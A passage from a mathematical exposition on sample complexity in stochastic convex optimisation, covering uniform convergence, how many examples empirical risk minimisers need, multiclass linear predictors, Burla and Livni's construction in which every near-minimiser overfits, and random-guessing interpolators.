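Feldman's original losses can match the noise much better. For any pattern of signs, with probability at least 0.63, some vector in U belongs to exactly those training sets whose sign is 1. At that vector, the losses are high where the sign is 1 and low where it is −1. The expected maximum is therefore above 0.15 for every n up to d/6, compared with at most 1/√n for linear predictions.

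Linear prediction also helps under an ℓ₁ constraint. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 and every coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1, the bound of Kakade and colleagues on the expected maximum gap becomes 2√(2 ln(2d)/n), so the number of examples needed grows only with log d. For general convex losses on the same ℓ₁ ball, an ERM can fail with d/6 examples.

The bound does depend on the ball's radius. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, give it as 2LB/√n for a ball of radius B with any centre. Without a constraint on w, the radius may be large, or there may be no minimiser. In logistic regression, for instance, if some w classifies every training example correctly, scaling up that w always lowers the training loss. For unconstrained gradient descent, Amir and colleagues show that using a ball around the origin can give a guarantee that needs 1/ε⁴ examples. They reduce this to about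 1/ε² by using a ball of constant radius around a point that depends on the distribution.

### Several predictions per example

A classifier with k classes usually computes one score for each class. Its parameters form a matrix W with k rows, and the loss is a function ℓ of the scores Wx. The learner searches the ball of radius 1 around a reference matrix W₀, such as the starting point of training. Distance is Euclidean over all the matrix entries.

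If ℓ is convex and 1-Lipschitz, stochastic gradient descent learns from about 1/ε² examples for any k, but Magen and Shamir (2023) proved in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* that uniform convergence can still fail. In their construction, W₀ maps each input to scores that identify it. One further column of W, which contributes to the scores of every input, encodes a high or low loss for each input. ℓ uses both parts of the scores to look up the loss for that input, so changing this column can produce any pattern of high and low losses. Magen and Shamir consider linear predictors more natural than the earlier "synthetic constructions", but their example needs a number of outputs exponential in the number of inputs.

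In *Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction*, Schliserman and Koren (2024) reduced this to a linear number by using Feldman's nearly orthogonal vectors to encode both the inputs and the lists. They proved that an arbitrary ERM needs about k/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches an upper bound by Maurer. The dimension-free guarantee for a single prediction therefore does not extend to all convex losses of many predictions.

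Common multiclass losses satisfy a stronger condition. In multinomial logistic regression, the loss on an example of class y with scores s₁, …, s_k is

log(exp s₁ + … + exp s_k) − s_y.

If no score changes by more than t, this loss changes by at most 2t, however many scores change. A loss that is only 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm could change by t√k. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) uses the stronger condition to prove bounds that grow only logarithmically with k for multinomial logistic regression and a widely used multiclass support vector machine. Some growth with k is unavoidable under this condition alone, because Magen and Shamir's loss also satisfies it, and the logarithm of their k is proportional to the number of inputs.

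The choice of norm also matters for gradient descent on data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin. *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification* (Schliserman and Koren, 2025) proves risk bounds for losses that decay exponentially. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes k if the loss is smooth in the L∞ norm of the score differences. If the loss is smooth only in the Euclidean norm, linear growth with k is unavoidable.

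### The objection to worst-case losses

The multiclass results partly address the reviewer's doubt that any single training example could produce Feldman's losses. Schliserman and Koren turn any d-dimensional SCO problem into linear prediction with d + 2 outputs. They draw 2n convex losses f(·, zⱼ) from the original problem and give each a numbered input. For every input, d of the outputs contain the same vector w, and the other two encode the input's number i as a point on a quarter-circle. The function ℓ compares this point with the code for every j and selects the matching loss, f(w, zᵢ). A learner with excess risk ε on the prediction problem then gives a learner with excess risk at most 2ε + 10/√n on the original problem.

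Each example is now an ordinary input vector, and ℓ is the same for all of them. But ℓ encodes all 2n convex losses, and the column lengths of W₀ grow like n², so ℓ is hardly a standard loss. The reviewer's doubt about practical relevance remains reasonable.

Another reviewer of Feldman's paper wrote that lower bounds matter more when the construction is not too extreme, and expected that richer but more natural classes might do better. The logarithmic multiclass bounds are an example. Feldman also asks whether a broader class could cover most practical problems and still have uniform convergence with little or no dependence on the dimension.

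Burla and Livni discuss a related criticism of their work, that it considers typical minimisers but not typical problems. They reply that stochastic gradient descent, regularised ERM and suitably stable versions of gradient descent learn every convex problem with Lipschitz losses on the unit ball, including the artificial ones. A single counterexample, however unusual its losses, is enough to show that the general explanation for this success can't be that minimisers of convex training losses generally have low population risk.

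This is a good reason to study worst-case losses when asking why these algorithms always work, but it is not evidence that ERM overfits on the losses people use in practice. The reply also depends on the Lipschitz condition. For the steep losses on the disc, L is m²/2, so the stability bound for regularised ERM, 2L²/(λn), gives no useful guarantee.

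## How many examples an arbitrary minimiser needs

By Feldman's theorem, an ERM can still have excess risk 1/4 after d/6 examples. The target excess risk ε is usually much smaller, and the number of examples needed then depends on both ε and d. The covering argument gives an upper bound of about d/ε² for both uniform convergence and ERM. Feldman proved that uniform convergence needs that many, but obtained a lower bound of only d/ε for ERM. In 2023, Carmon and colleagues showed that about d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every minimiser. ERM therefore needs fewer examples than uniform convergence, but far more than the best algorithms.

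### Two lower bounds from one construction

Both of Feldman's bounds use the set U of nearly orthogonal vectors. Each example is a subset V of U, and a vector v in U has loss 1 if V contains it and 1/2 if not. The origin always has loss 1/2, the lowest possible value.

For uniform convergence, V contains each vector with probability 1/2, as before, so F(v) = 3/4. If a fraction p of the training sets contain v, then

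F_S(v) = 1/2 + p/2.

The training loss of v is therefore at least ε below its population risk whenever p ≤ 1/2 − 2ε. Fair coin tosses satisfy this condition with probability at least 2^(−cnε²) for some constant c. There are at least 2^(d/6) vectors, each with its own independent tosses, so if n ≤ d/(6cε²), some vector probably has a training loss at least ε below its population risk.

Such a vector is usually not a minimiser, because its training loss is close to 3/4. To be a minimiser, it would have to be missing from every set in the training sample. For d = 600, ε = 0.01 and 2¹⁰⁰ vectors, uniform convergence almost certainly still fails with 80,000 examples. But with 110 examples, the chance that at least one vector appears in none of the sets is below 0.1%. Otherwise, every ERM has zero excess risk.

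To make ERM fail at higher accuracy, Feldman makes membership of V rarer. For ε below 1/4, let V contain each vector with probability 2ε. Then

F(v) = 2ε · 1 + (1 − 2ε) · (1/2) = 1/2 + ε,

so an ERM that returns an unseen vector has excess risk exactly ε. This is a smaller error than before, but it takes more examples to expose it. A given vector is missing from all n training sets with probability

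(1 − 2ε)ⁿ ≥ e^(−4εn).

Since U has at least e^(d/8) vectors, the expected number of unseen vectors is at least 1 when n ≤ d/(32ε). As in the original proof, at least one vector is then unseen with probability 0.63 or more. So 1,875 examples can be too few when d = 600 and ε = 0.01.

Even with one parameter, every method needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to detect a slight bias in a coin. So in the worst case, ERM needs at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples.

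### Why the gap mattered

For a million parameters and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower bound is 10⁸ and the covering bound is 10¹⁰. We would also need the true number to know whether uniform convergence explains when ERM works. In binary classification it does, up to logarithmic factors. If ERM had needed d/ε² examples in SCO, uniform convergence would have explained the worst minimiser's performance there too. Feldman could not settle the question, and described proving any lower bound that grows faster than d/ε + 1/ε² as an interesting open problem.

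A partial answer came in 2017. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization* proves that if the losses are smooth, convex and non-negative, and F is Lipschitz, every ERM has excess risk of order

d/n + √(F(w*)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. When F(w*) is at most 1, this corresponds to about d/ε + 1/ε² examples. But the first term also grows in proportion to the smoothness constant β. A loss with kinks may need β of order 1/ε before a smooth function can approximate it to within ε, and the bound then returns to d/ε² examples. The general Lipschitz case therefore needed a different argument.

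### The theorem for every near-minimiser

Carmon and colleagues assume that the losses are convex and 1-Lipschitz on the unit ball, with values between −1 and 1. Subtracting f(0, z) from each loss ensures the last condition. Let ε be between 0 and 1, and suppose that

n ≥ 3d ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε².

Then, with probability at least 3/4, every point w in the ball satisfies the following implication:

if F_S(w) ≤ F_S(w*) + ε, then F(w) ≤ F(w*) + 40ε.

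Every exact minimiser and every ε-minimiser meets the condition on the left, because the minimum of F_S is at most F_S(w*). It therefore doesn't matter which algorithm found the point or whether it stopped slightly short of the minimum.

The factor of 40 makes the explicit bound large. To guarantee an excess risk of 0.01, we have to set ε = 0.00025. With a million parameters, the theorem requires about 140 billion examples, compared with about 530 billion for the covering argument in the first section. For an excess risk of 0.1 with 1,000 parameters, the covering argument requires fewer examples, 3.5 million against 18 million. The new bound's advantage grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε as the target excess risk shrinks.

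### Rare events and nearly fair coins

The improvement arises because some coins are easier to tell apart than others. Suppose one coin lands heads 1% of the time and another 2%. In 1,000 tosses, the first gives about 10 heads, with a standard deviation of 3, and the second about 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so we can usually tell which is which. If the probabilities are 50% and 51%, the expected numbers are 500 and 510, but the standard deviation is 16. It takes about 17,000 tosses to separate these two coins equally well.

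It generally takes on the order of 1/ε tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one that lands heads with probability 2ε, because the number of heads in n tosses has a standard deviation of only about √(εn). If the coins are nearly fair and their heads probabilities differ by ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses, because the standard deviation is about √n/2.

The excess risk of w is the mean of f(w, z) − f(w*, z). These differences can be large and positive or large and negative, and still almost cancel on average. Carmon and colleagues subtract a linear function from each difference so that the remainder is never negative. A non-negative quantity with a small mean can only rarely be large.

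### Subtracting the tangent at the population minimiser

The linear functions come from the first-order optimality condition at w*. Because w* minimises F over W, we can choose a subgradient g_z of each loss at w* so that their mean G = E[g_z] satisfies

⟨G, w − w*⟩ ≥ 0 for every w in W.

So no step from w* to another point of W lowers the linear approximation to F. If w* is strictly inside the ball, steps in all directions are possible, so G must be zero.

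For a one-parameter example, let the loss be |w − z|, where z is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The population minimiser is w* = 0. At w*, the loss for z = 1 has slope −1. The loss for z = 0 has a kink at w*, so we can choose any slope from −1 to 1. Choosing 2/3 gives G = 0.6 · (2/3) − 0.4 = 0.

The Bregman divergence of a loss is its height above the tangent at w*:

B_z(w) = f(w, z) − f(w*, z) − ⟨g_z, w − w*⟩.

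The divergence is never negative, by the subgradient inequality, and it is at most 4 because the loss is 1-Lipschitz and the ball has diameter 2. In the example, for w between 0 and 1, the plain difference in loss is w when z = 0 and −w when z = 1, and the divergence is w/3 when z = 0 and zero when z = 1. Both have mean 0.2w, which is the excess risk.

Let B(w) be the expected divergence, B_S(w) its average over the training sample, and G_S the average of the subgradients g_z over the sample. Then

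F(w) − F(w*) = B(w) + ⟨G, w − w*⟩,

F_S(w) − F_S(w*) = B_S(w) + ⟨G_S, w − w*⟩.

The proof has to show that no point has both a high population risk and a training loss close to that of w*. It treats the two terms on the right separately.

### The union bound for the divergence

Suppose first that w* is inside the ball, so that G = 0 and B(w) is the excess risk. A random quantity between 0 and 4 with mean μ has variance at most 4μ. Bernstein's inequality, which improves on Hoeffding's when the variance is small, then gives

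P(B_S(w) ≤ B(w)/2) ≤ exp(−n · B(w)/40)

for any fixed w. If B(w) is above 16ε, the probability that B_S(w) is at most 8ε is therefore no more than e^(−2εn/5). The exponent contains ε, whereas the exponent in the covering argument contained ε².

The rest resembles the covering argument. Carmon and colleagues take a net with spacing ε/3, which has at most (12/ε)^d points. The probability that any of its points has B above 16ε but B_S at most 8ε is at most

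(12/ε)^d · e^(−2εn/5).

This is small once n is larger than about (5/2) · d ln(12/ε)/ε, which explains the first term in the theorem. Feldman's lower bound shows that the union bound loses at most a logarithmic factor here. In the construction with inclusion probability 2ε, the losses are flat around w* = 0, so we can take every g_z to be zero. The divergence of a vector v is then 1/2 if V contains v and 0 otherwise. Each sampled set V contains a given vector with probability 2ε, and the ERM searches for a vector that none of the n sampled sets contains.

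### The linear term and the boundary

The other term, ⟨G_S, w − w*⟩, could lower the training loss at w even when B_S(w) is large. But no net is necessary to control it, because it is at most 2‖G_S‖ in absolute value for every w at once. When G = 0, G_S is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero and length at most 1, so

E‖G_S‖² ≤ 1/n.

By Markov's inequality, ‖G_S‖ exceeds ε with probability at most 1/(nε²). This is at most 1/40 when n ≥ 40/ε², which gives the second term in the theorem. The bound does not depend on the dimension, because independent vectors largely cancel in a Euclidean space of any dimension.

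Now suppose that ‖G_S‖ ≤ ε and that w has a training loss of at most F_S(w*) + ε. Then

B_S(w) ≤ ε + 2ε = 3ε.

If the excess risk of w were more than 40ε, the nearest point of the net would have B above 16ε and B_S below 8ε. The union bound shows that such a point is unlikely to exist.

When w* is on the boundary of the ball, G need not be zero, and a point can have a high excess risk but a small divergence. In the coin example from the first section, with loss −kw, the divergence is zero everywhere and the linear term accounts for the whole excess risk. By the same calculation as before, ‖G_S − G‖ is probably at most ε. For a near-minimiser w, B_S(w) is non-negative, so ⟨G_S, w − w*⟩ is at most ε. Replacing G_S with G changes this by at most 2ε, and therefore

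0 ≤ ⟨G, w − w*⟩ ≤ 3ε.

The linear term thus contributes at most 3ε to the excess risk of a near-minimiser, and any excess beyond that must come from B(w). The left-hand inequality, which is the optimality condition, also implies that B_S(w) is still at most 3ε. The rest of the proof is the same.

The argument depends on convexity because a non-convex loss can fall below its tangent, which can make the divergence negative. The result itself can also fail without convexity. Cheng and colleagues showed that every algorithm can then need about d/ε² examples.

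### Other norms

Carmon and colleagues also prove a version for the unit ball of any norm, with losses that are 1-Lipschitz with respect to that norm. In every norm, the unit ball has a net whose size is exponential in d, so the term of order d/ε, with its logarithm, stays the same. The linear term depends on the norm. For losses between −1 and 1, a sufficient number of examples for confidence 1 − δ is of order

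(d/ε) · log(1/ε) + R(ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

Here R(ε) is the number of examples needed to control linear losses. It is based on the measure of fit to random noise that gave the bound for generalised linear models, which is the largest value of

(1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ⟨gᵢ, w⟩

over the unit ball, with random signs σᵢ. R(ε) is the smallest n for which the mean of this maximum is below ε/2 whenever the vectors gᵢ are possible gradients of 1-Lipschitz linear losses.

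In the Euclidean norm, R(ε) is of order 1/ε², which gives the earlier theorem. In the ℓ₁ norm, R(ε) is of order (log d)/ε², so an arbitrary minimiser needs about d/ε + (log d)/ε² examples, while the best algorithms need only about (log d)/ε². With a million parameters and ε = 0.01, an arbitrary minimiser needs about 10⁸ examples and the best algorithms need about 10⁵.

In the ℓ∞ norm, R(ε) is of order d/ε², which is larger than the first term, so ERM loses its advantage over uniform convergence. Cheng and colleagues show that no algorithm can do better, even for linear losses. In their construction, the best point is a corner of the cube, given by d hidden signs. Each example picks one coordinate at random and gives a sign for it that is correct only slightly more than half the time. Identifying each hidden sign therefore takes about 1/ε² examples of its coordinate, and each example covers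 only one of the d coordinates. The divergence of a linear loss is zero, so all of the difficulty is in the linear term.

### Two separations

For the Euclidean ball, the results give three different sample complexities. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Excess risk at most ε for every minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 10⁸ |
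| Excess risk at most ε for the best algorithms | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |

The first separation, between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸, is a factor of 1/ε. With a sample size between these values, the training loss can be a poor estimate of the population risk at some points of the ball, but these points are not minimisers. Estimating the risk of an arbitrary point from its training loss would require uniform convergence, but minimising the training loss does not. Uniform convergence therefore overstates the number of examples ERM needs, even when we know nothing about how the algorithm chooses among minimisers.

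This also qualifies Feldman's remark that convexity does not reduce the number of examples needed in the worst case. The remark still holds for uniform convergence. For ERM, the number is still proportional to d, but convexity improves its dependence on ε, from d/ε² to d/ε.

Carmon and colleagues compare the two terms for ERM with two kinds of classification problem. The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε in a realisable problem, where some hypothesis makes no errors, and like 1/ε² in an agnostic problem, where the labels may be noisy and there may be no perfect hypothesis. The number an ERM needs in SCO includes both terms, but the dimension multiplies only the 1/ε term. Feldman's construction fits this comparison, since the origin has the lowest possible loss on every example, like a perfect hypothesis in a realisable problem.

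The second separation, between 10⁸ and 10⁴, is a factor of dε. It arises because an ERM may choose a bad minimiser, and Feldman's lower bound means that no proof covering all minimisers can remove it. To do better, an algorithm needs some further property, such as the stability that regularisation provides. The difference is large even with explicit constants. With a million parameters, an ERM can still have excess risk 0.01 after about 3.1 million examples, whereas 160,000 examples are enough for regularised minimisation to achieve an excess risk of at most 0.01 with probability at least 1/2.

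The second separation disappears when d is at most about 1/ε, because the term 1/ε² is then the larger of the two. For ε = 0.01, an arbitrary minimiser with up to about 100 parameters is as good as the best algorithms, up to constants and logarithms. We can also fix n and ask what excess risk to expect, which for the worst ERM is of order

d/n + 1/√n.

The dimension d starts to matter once it exceeds √n, which is about 10,000 parameters for 10⁸ examples. At a million parameters, the worst minimiser has an excess risk of about 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the best algorithms. Uniform convergence holds only to an accuracy of about 0.1 at that size.

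Feldman's bad minimiser comes from a rule designed to search for unseen vectors, but an ordinary algorithm can do equally badly. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) proves this for gradient descent with a common choice of step size. The lower bound of d/ε still concerns the worst minimiser, since the origin is a good minimiser in the construction used to prove the bound.

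## When every minimiser overfits

The origin minimises the training loss in all of Feldman's examples with bounded slopes, up to a shift, so an ERM with a sensible tie-breaking rule learns them. In February 2026, Burla and Livni constructed a problem where tie-breaking does not help. For every n, their construction gives a distribution over 1-Lipschitz convex losses on the unit ball in d = 6n dimensions. With probability at least 1/2, the empirical risk has a single minimiser, and its excess risk is above a positive constant that does not depend on n. The same is true of every ε-minimiser when ε is at most a small constant times n^(−3/2). The problem is still learnable, because regularised minimisation has an expected excess risk of at most 2/√n on any problem of this kind.

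This answers both of Feldman's questions. The minimiser is unique because the losses are strongly convex, with λ = n^(−3/2). Any point whose excess risk is below the constant must have a training loss that exceeds the minimum by a margin of at least order n^(−3/2). Since d = 6n, this margin is of order d^(−3/2), which is polynomial in 1/d, as Feldman wanted. With a suitable step size, gradient descent gets within this margin of the minimum in O(d³) steps.

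### Why random noise is not enough

An obvious way to remove the good minimisers is to add a term ⟨w, δ⟩ to Feldman's function, where δ is a random vector included in each example. The average of n such vectors is almost never zero, so the origin no longer minimises the training loss. If the added term happened to slope down towards an unseen vector, the minimiser would overfit.

Burla and Livni explain why this does not work. Uniform convergence holds for linear losses in any dimension, so the average noise vector's inner products with all the possible bad minimisers are simultaneously close to their expected values. Those expected values do not depend on the sample, and no single direction slopes down towards every vector that might turn out to be unseen. The remaining fluctuation has length about 1/√n. If the noise is independent of the examples, this fluctuation has a random direction,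 and the earlier volume calculation showed that almost all directions are harmless.

Noise that depends on the example is more useful, because its average can identify the sample. But this average adds a separate contribution from each example, whereas the entries of a codeword depend jointly on many message bits. Turning the average into a codeword therefore requires a nonlinear function that is also convex.

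### A link from the sample to the codeword

The simpler version of the construction uses d = 6n² dimensions. Each example is a position i drawn uniformly from 1 to k, where k = 2n². The probability that n draws contain no repeats is above 3/4, and we assume from here on that there are none.

The parameters form two blocks, w = (m, c). The message block m has k coordinates, one for each position, and the code block c has 2k. Two vectors describe a sample S:

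- The record r_S has k entries, which are 1 in the positions that S contains and 0 elsewhere. Its length is √n.
- The bad codeword b_S encodes the message with −1 in the positions that S contains and 1 everywhere else. We scale it to length 1.

For example, if n = 2, there are eight positions. If the sample consists of positions 3 and 5, the record is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and b_S encodes the message (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1).

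The code block uses the version of Feldman's function based on error-correcting codes. The codewords are vectors of length 1, and any two different codewords have an inner product below 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1/2. The function h(c, i) is the larger of (1/2)(1 − ρ/2) and the greatest inner product of c with any codeword whose message has a 1 in position i. The factor of 1/2 is there because the minimiser turns out to be half a codeword.

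The full loss is

f(w, i) = h(c, i) − mᵢ + max{0, q(w)} + ‖m‖²/(2√n) + κ‖c‖²,

where κ is a small positive number and q is the link between the blocks:

q(w) = max over S′ of [⟨r_S′, m⟩/(2n) − κ⟨b_S′, c⟩].

The maximum runs over all samples S′ without repeats, so the loss does not depend on the sample the learner receives. Every term is convex because q is a maximum of linear functions.

On the sample S, the terms −mᵢ average to −⟨r_S, m⟩/n, so the training loss falls as m moves towards r_S, the record of S. The inner product ⟨r_S′, r_S⟩ is the number of positions that S′ and S share, which is n for S itself and at most n − 1 for any other sample. So once m points towards r_S, the entry for S is the largest in q, provided κ is small enough that the code terms don't change which entry is largest. That entry contains −κ⟨b_S, c⟩, so the training loss also falls as c moves towards b_S, the codeword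 that overfits S.

A maximum of linear functions is convex but a minimum is not, so q has to increase the loss as m aligns with a record. The term −⟨r_S, m⟩/n is twice as strong as this increase, so m moves towards the record anyway.

### Setting the gradient to zero

Let κ = 1/(8n^(3/2)). The candidate for the minimiser is

m = r_S/(2√n), c = b_S/2.

Both blocks have length 1/2, so the point has length √(1/2), or about 0.71, and lies inside the ball. Suppose for now that h is flat around c on every training example, and that S gives the largest entry in q, with a positive value. The gradient of the training loss is then

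in m: −r_S/n + r_S/(2n) + m/√n = 0,

in c: −κb_S + 2κc = 0.

To check the first assumption, let i be a training example. The message of b_S has −1 in position i, so b_S differs from every codeword used in h(c, i). The inner product of b_S with each of these codewords is below 1 − ρ/2, so the inner product of c = b_S/2 with each is below (1 − ρ/2)/2. So h stays at its minimum in a small region around c.

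For the second, the entry for S in q equals

1/(4√n) − κ/2,

which is positive. Any other sample shares at most n − 1 positions with S, so its entry is at most

1/(4√n) − 1/(4n^(3/2)) + κ/2.

The entry for S is larger whenever κ is below 1/(4n^(3/2)), and our κ is half that bound. The gradient at the candidate is therefore zero. Since the training loss is strongly convex, the candidate is its only minimiser.

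A fresh example is a position outside the sample with probability 1 − 1/(2n). The message of b_S has a 1 there, so h is at least ⟨b_S/2, b_S⟩ = 1/2, which is ρ/4 above its minimum. The other terms of the loss also have a higher mean at this point than at the origin. The excess risk is therefore at least

(1 − 1/(2n)) · ρ/4 ≥ ρ/8.

The losses are 4-Lipschitz, so dividing them by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz problem with an excess risk of at least ρ/32.

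Regularisation prevents overfitting here by keeping the code block small. Adding the penalty ‖w‖²/√n (λ = 2/√n in the earlier notation) to the original losses changes the second equation to −κb_S + 2κc + 2c/√n = 0, so c = b_S/(16n + 2). This vector is so short that h is flat around it on every possible example. The message block shrinks only from r_S/(2√n) to r_S/(6√n).

### Near-minimisers and linear dimension

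The same construction also works for approximate minimisers. The training loss is 2κ-strongly convex, so an ε-minimiser is at most √(ε/κ) away from the exact one. Moving that far changes the population risk of the 4-Lipschitz losses by at most 4√(ε/κ). If ε is at most κρ²/4096, the change is at most ρ/16, and the excess risk is still at least ρ/16. This threshold for ε is of order n^(−3/2), because κ is.

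The simple version needs dimension d = 6n², so it makes ERM fail only for n up to about √(d/6), or 10 examples when d = 600. Burla and Livni reduce the dimension to d = 6n by using only k = 2n positions. Repeats are then common, so Burla and Livni also change the record, making each example i contribute a vector with 1/n − 2 in position i and 1/n everywhere else. The average of this vector over all positions i is zero, so the linear term doesn't affect the population risk.

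The sum of these vectors over the sample is a record whose entry in position j is 1 minus twice the number of times j occurs, so it is 1 if j is unseen and −1 or lower if j is seen. The signs of the record therefore give the message of the bad codeword, even when positions repeat. The link takes its maximum over all 2^k sign patterns instead of over samples without repeats.

The record no longer has a fixed length, but the minimiser stays inside the ball if the length is at most 3√n. The mean squared length is 4n − 2, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at least 5/9. At least half of the positions are unseen on every sample. For these losses, which are 7-Lipschitz, the exact minimiser then has an excess risk of at least

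min{ρ/12, ρ/(72λn^(3/2))},

where λ is the strong convexity of the code block, which can be at most 1/√n.

The constants are small. For λ = 1/(6n^(3/2)), the bound is ρ/12, or ρ/84 after rescaling the losses to be 1-Lipschitz. If ρ = 0.1, the general guarantee of 2/√n for regularised minimisation falls below the rescaled bound only when n exceeds about 2.8 million. The theorem therefore concerns how the excess risk behaves as n grows, and its explicit numbers are much less striking than those for Feldman's original example.

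### Curvature and the remaining factor of √n

The stability argument for strongly convex losses bounds the expected excess risk of the minimiser by 2/(λn), which is 2√n when λ = n^(−3/2). The excess risk of a 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball is at most 2, so the bound is vacuous at this λ and does not conflict with the new theorem.

A second theorem covers stronger curvature. For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni obtain an excess risk of order at least

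1/(λn^(3/2))

for every ε-minimiser with ε up to order 1/(λn³), again with probability at least 1/2 and in 6n dimensions. This is smaller than the upper bound of order 1/(λn) by a factor of √n.

Part of this factor comes from the strength that Burla and Livni choose for the link. Suppose the code block has curvature λ and the link pulls it towards b_S with strength κ. The minimiser then has c = (κ/λ)b_S, and its excess risk is proportional to κ/λ. They keep κ at order n^(−3/2) throughout this range of λ, but the same argument works for larger κ. Since c has length κ/λ, the code terms of any two entries in q differ by at most 2κ²/λ. The message term of the correct entry exceeds that of any other by order n^(−3/2). The link therefore still selects the right codeword when κ is a small constant times √(λ/n^(3/2)).

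With that choice, the excess risk of the exact minimiser is of order at least

1/√(λn^(3/2)),

which matches the upper bound at λ = n^(−1/2), up to a constant. Burla and Livni use a pull of this size in their lower bound for gradient descent. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bounds are:

| Curvature λ | Upper bound 1/(λn) | Burla and Livni's theorem, 1/(λn^(3/2)) | Stronger pull, 1/√(λn^(3/2)) |
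|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The uncertainty is greatest at λ = 1/n, where the worst excess risk lies between order n^(−1/4) and a constant. Burla and Livni illustrate their theorem close to this point, at λ = n^(−1.01), where it gives an excess risk of order n^(−0.49), slightly worse than the n^(−1/2) that other methods achieve. The stronger pull gives about n^(−0.25).

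In their slides for ICML 2026, Burla and Livni still listed the gap between 1/(λn^(3/2)) and 1/(λn) as open. They also asked whether smooth losses can show the same failure. This construction does not answer that question, because both h and q have kinks.

### How close to the minimum is too close

In every problem in this setting, regularised minimisation finds a point that learns well and has a training loss within order n^(−1/2) of the minimum. In Burla and Livni's problem, every point with a training loss within a small constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum fails to learn well. It is not known whether, for some ε between these two orders, there is a problem in which every point with a training loss within ε of the minimum fails. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the undecided range runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻².

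Their construction cannot be pushed further into this range just by a more careful analysis. In the simple version, keep the message block of the minimiser and set the code block to zero. The training loss goes up by only

κ/4 = 1/(32n^(3/2)),

but h is now at its minimum on every example, and the excess risk is at most 3/(8√n). So there is a good near-minimiser just outside the margin. To widen the margin, the construction would need a stronger pull towards the bad codeword, and a link that separates the samples more widely to support it.

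### Guessing until a solution fits

Burla and Livni's interest in typical minimisers comes from a debate about large neural networks. Such networks can often fit their training data perfectly, in many different ways, and still do well on new data. One explanation is that the training algorithm tends to find simple solutions, which is known as implicit bias. Another is that most solutions that fit the data generalise well, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters. To separate the two, Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed a thought experiment in which one picks a random solution that fits the data and sees how well it generalises.

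*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) describes the procedure for doing this, called Guess & Check. We fix a small tolerance ε, draw the parameters uniformly without looking at the training set, and compute the training loss. If the loss is at most ε, we return the parameters; otherwise we draw again. For convex losses whose minimum is not zero, it is natural to test instead whether the loss is within ε of the minimum.

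Guess & Check almost always succeeds on Feldman's original example in high dimensions. On Burla and Livni's problem, with a tolerance of a small constant times n^(−3/2), it fails on at least half of all samples. Every point that passes the test overfits on those samples, so the distribution of the guesses doesn't matter.

The procedure would also take impractically long. With the constants in the proof, every point that passes lies within about ρ/5,000 of the minimiser, a distance of at most 0.0001, so in 600 dimensions fewer than one guess in 10²³⁹⁹ would pass.

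This tiny probability is also why the result is compatible with positive theorems about Guess & Check. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove a generalisation bound based on the probability p that a random guess fits the training data. The procedure stops after about 1/p guesses, so it behaves much like a choice among 1/p hypotheses fixed in advance. A union bound over that many hypotheses gives a good guarantee when ln(1/p) is much smaller than n. In Burla and Livni's problem, ln(1/p) is at least 55n, so this kind of argument gives no guarantee.

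In neural networks, p can be much larger because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks with ReLU units, which output the positive part of their input. They suppose that a small network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, and draw a larger one of width W and depth D uniformly from those that fit the data to within a fixed tolerance. The small network can be built into the larger one in so many ways that these copies take up far more volume than the bad solutions. With high probability over the sample and the draw, the chance of a prediction error above the tolerance is of order

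wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 9 million weights. The guarantee depends on a small network that explains the data, and nothing in the definition of SCO provides a counterpart to this.

Even for networks, the answer depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves that for matrix factorisation, a simple model of a deep network, Guess & Check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. In the wide case, Guess & Check generalises provably worse than gradient descent.

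Experiments have also disagreed. Peleg and Hein, using at most 32 training examples, found that networks chosen at random from those that fit the data did worse than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical low-loss networks were often as good as gradient-trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested sizes in between, training image classifiers on 30, 300 and 600 examples and restricting the weights of the random networks to 1 and −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training set reach each level of test accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over a random choice generally shrank as the training set grew, which may reconcile the earlier findings.

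In a summary for the ICML conference, Burla and Livni conclude that "the algorithm used to choose among fitting solutions matters". Their own problem supports a slightly different conclusion, that a successful algorithm has to stop short of the minimum. The problem has only one exact minimiser and all the close approximations to it fail, so none of the solutions that fit best is a good choice.

### One bad problem and typical problems

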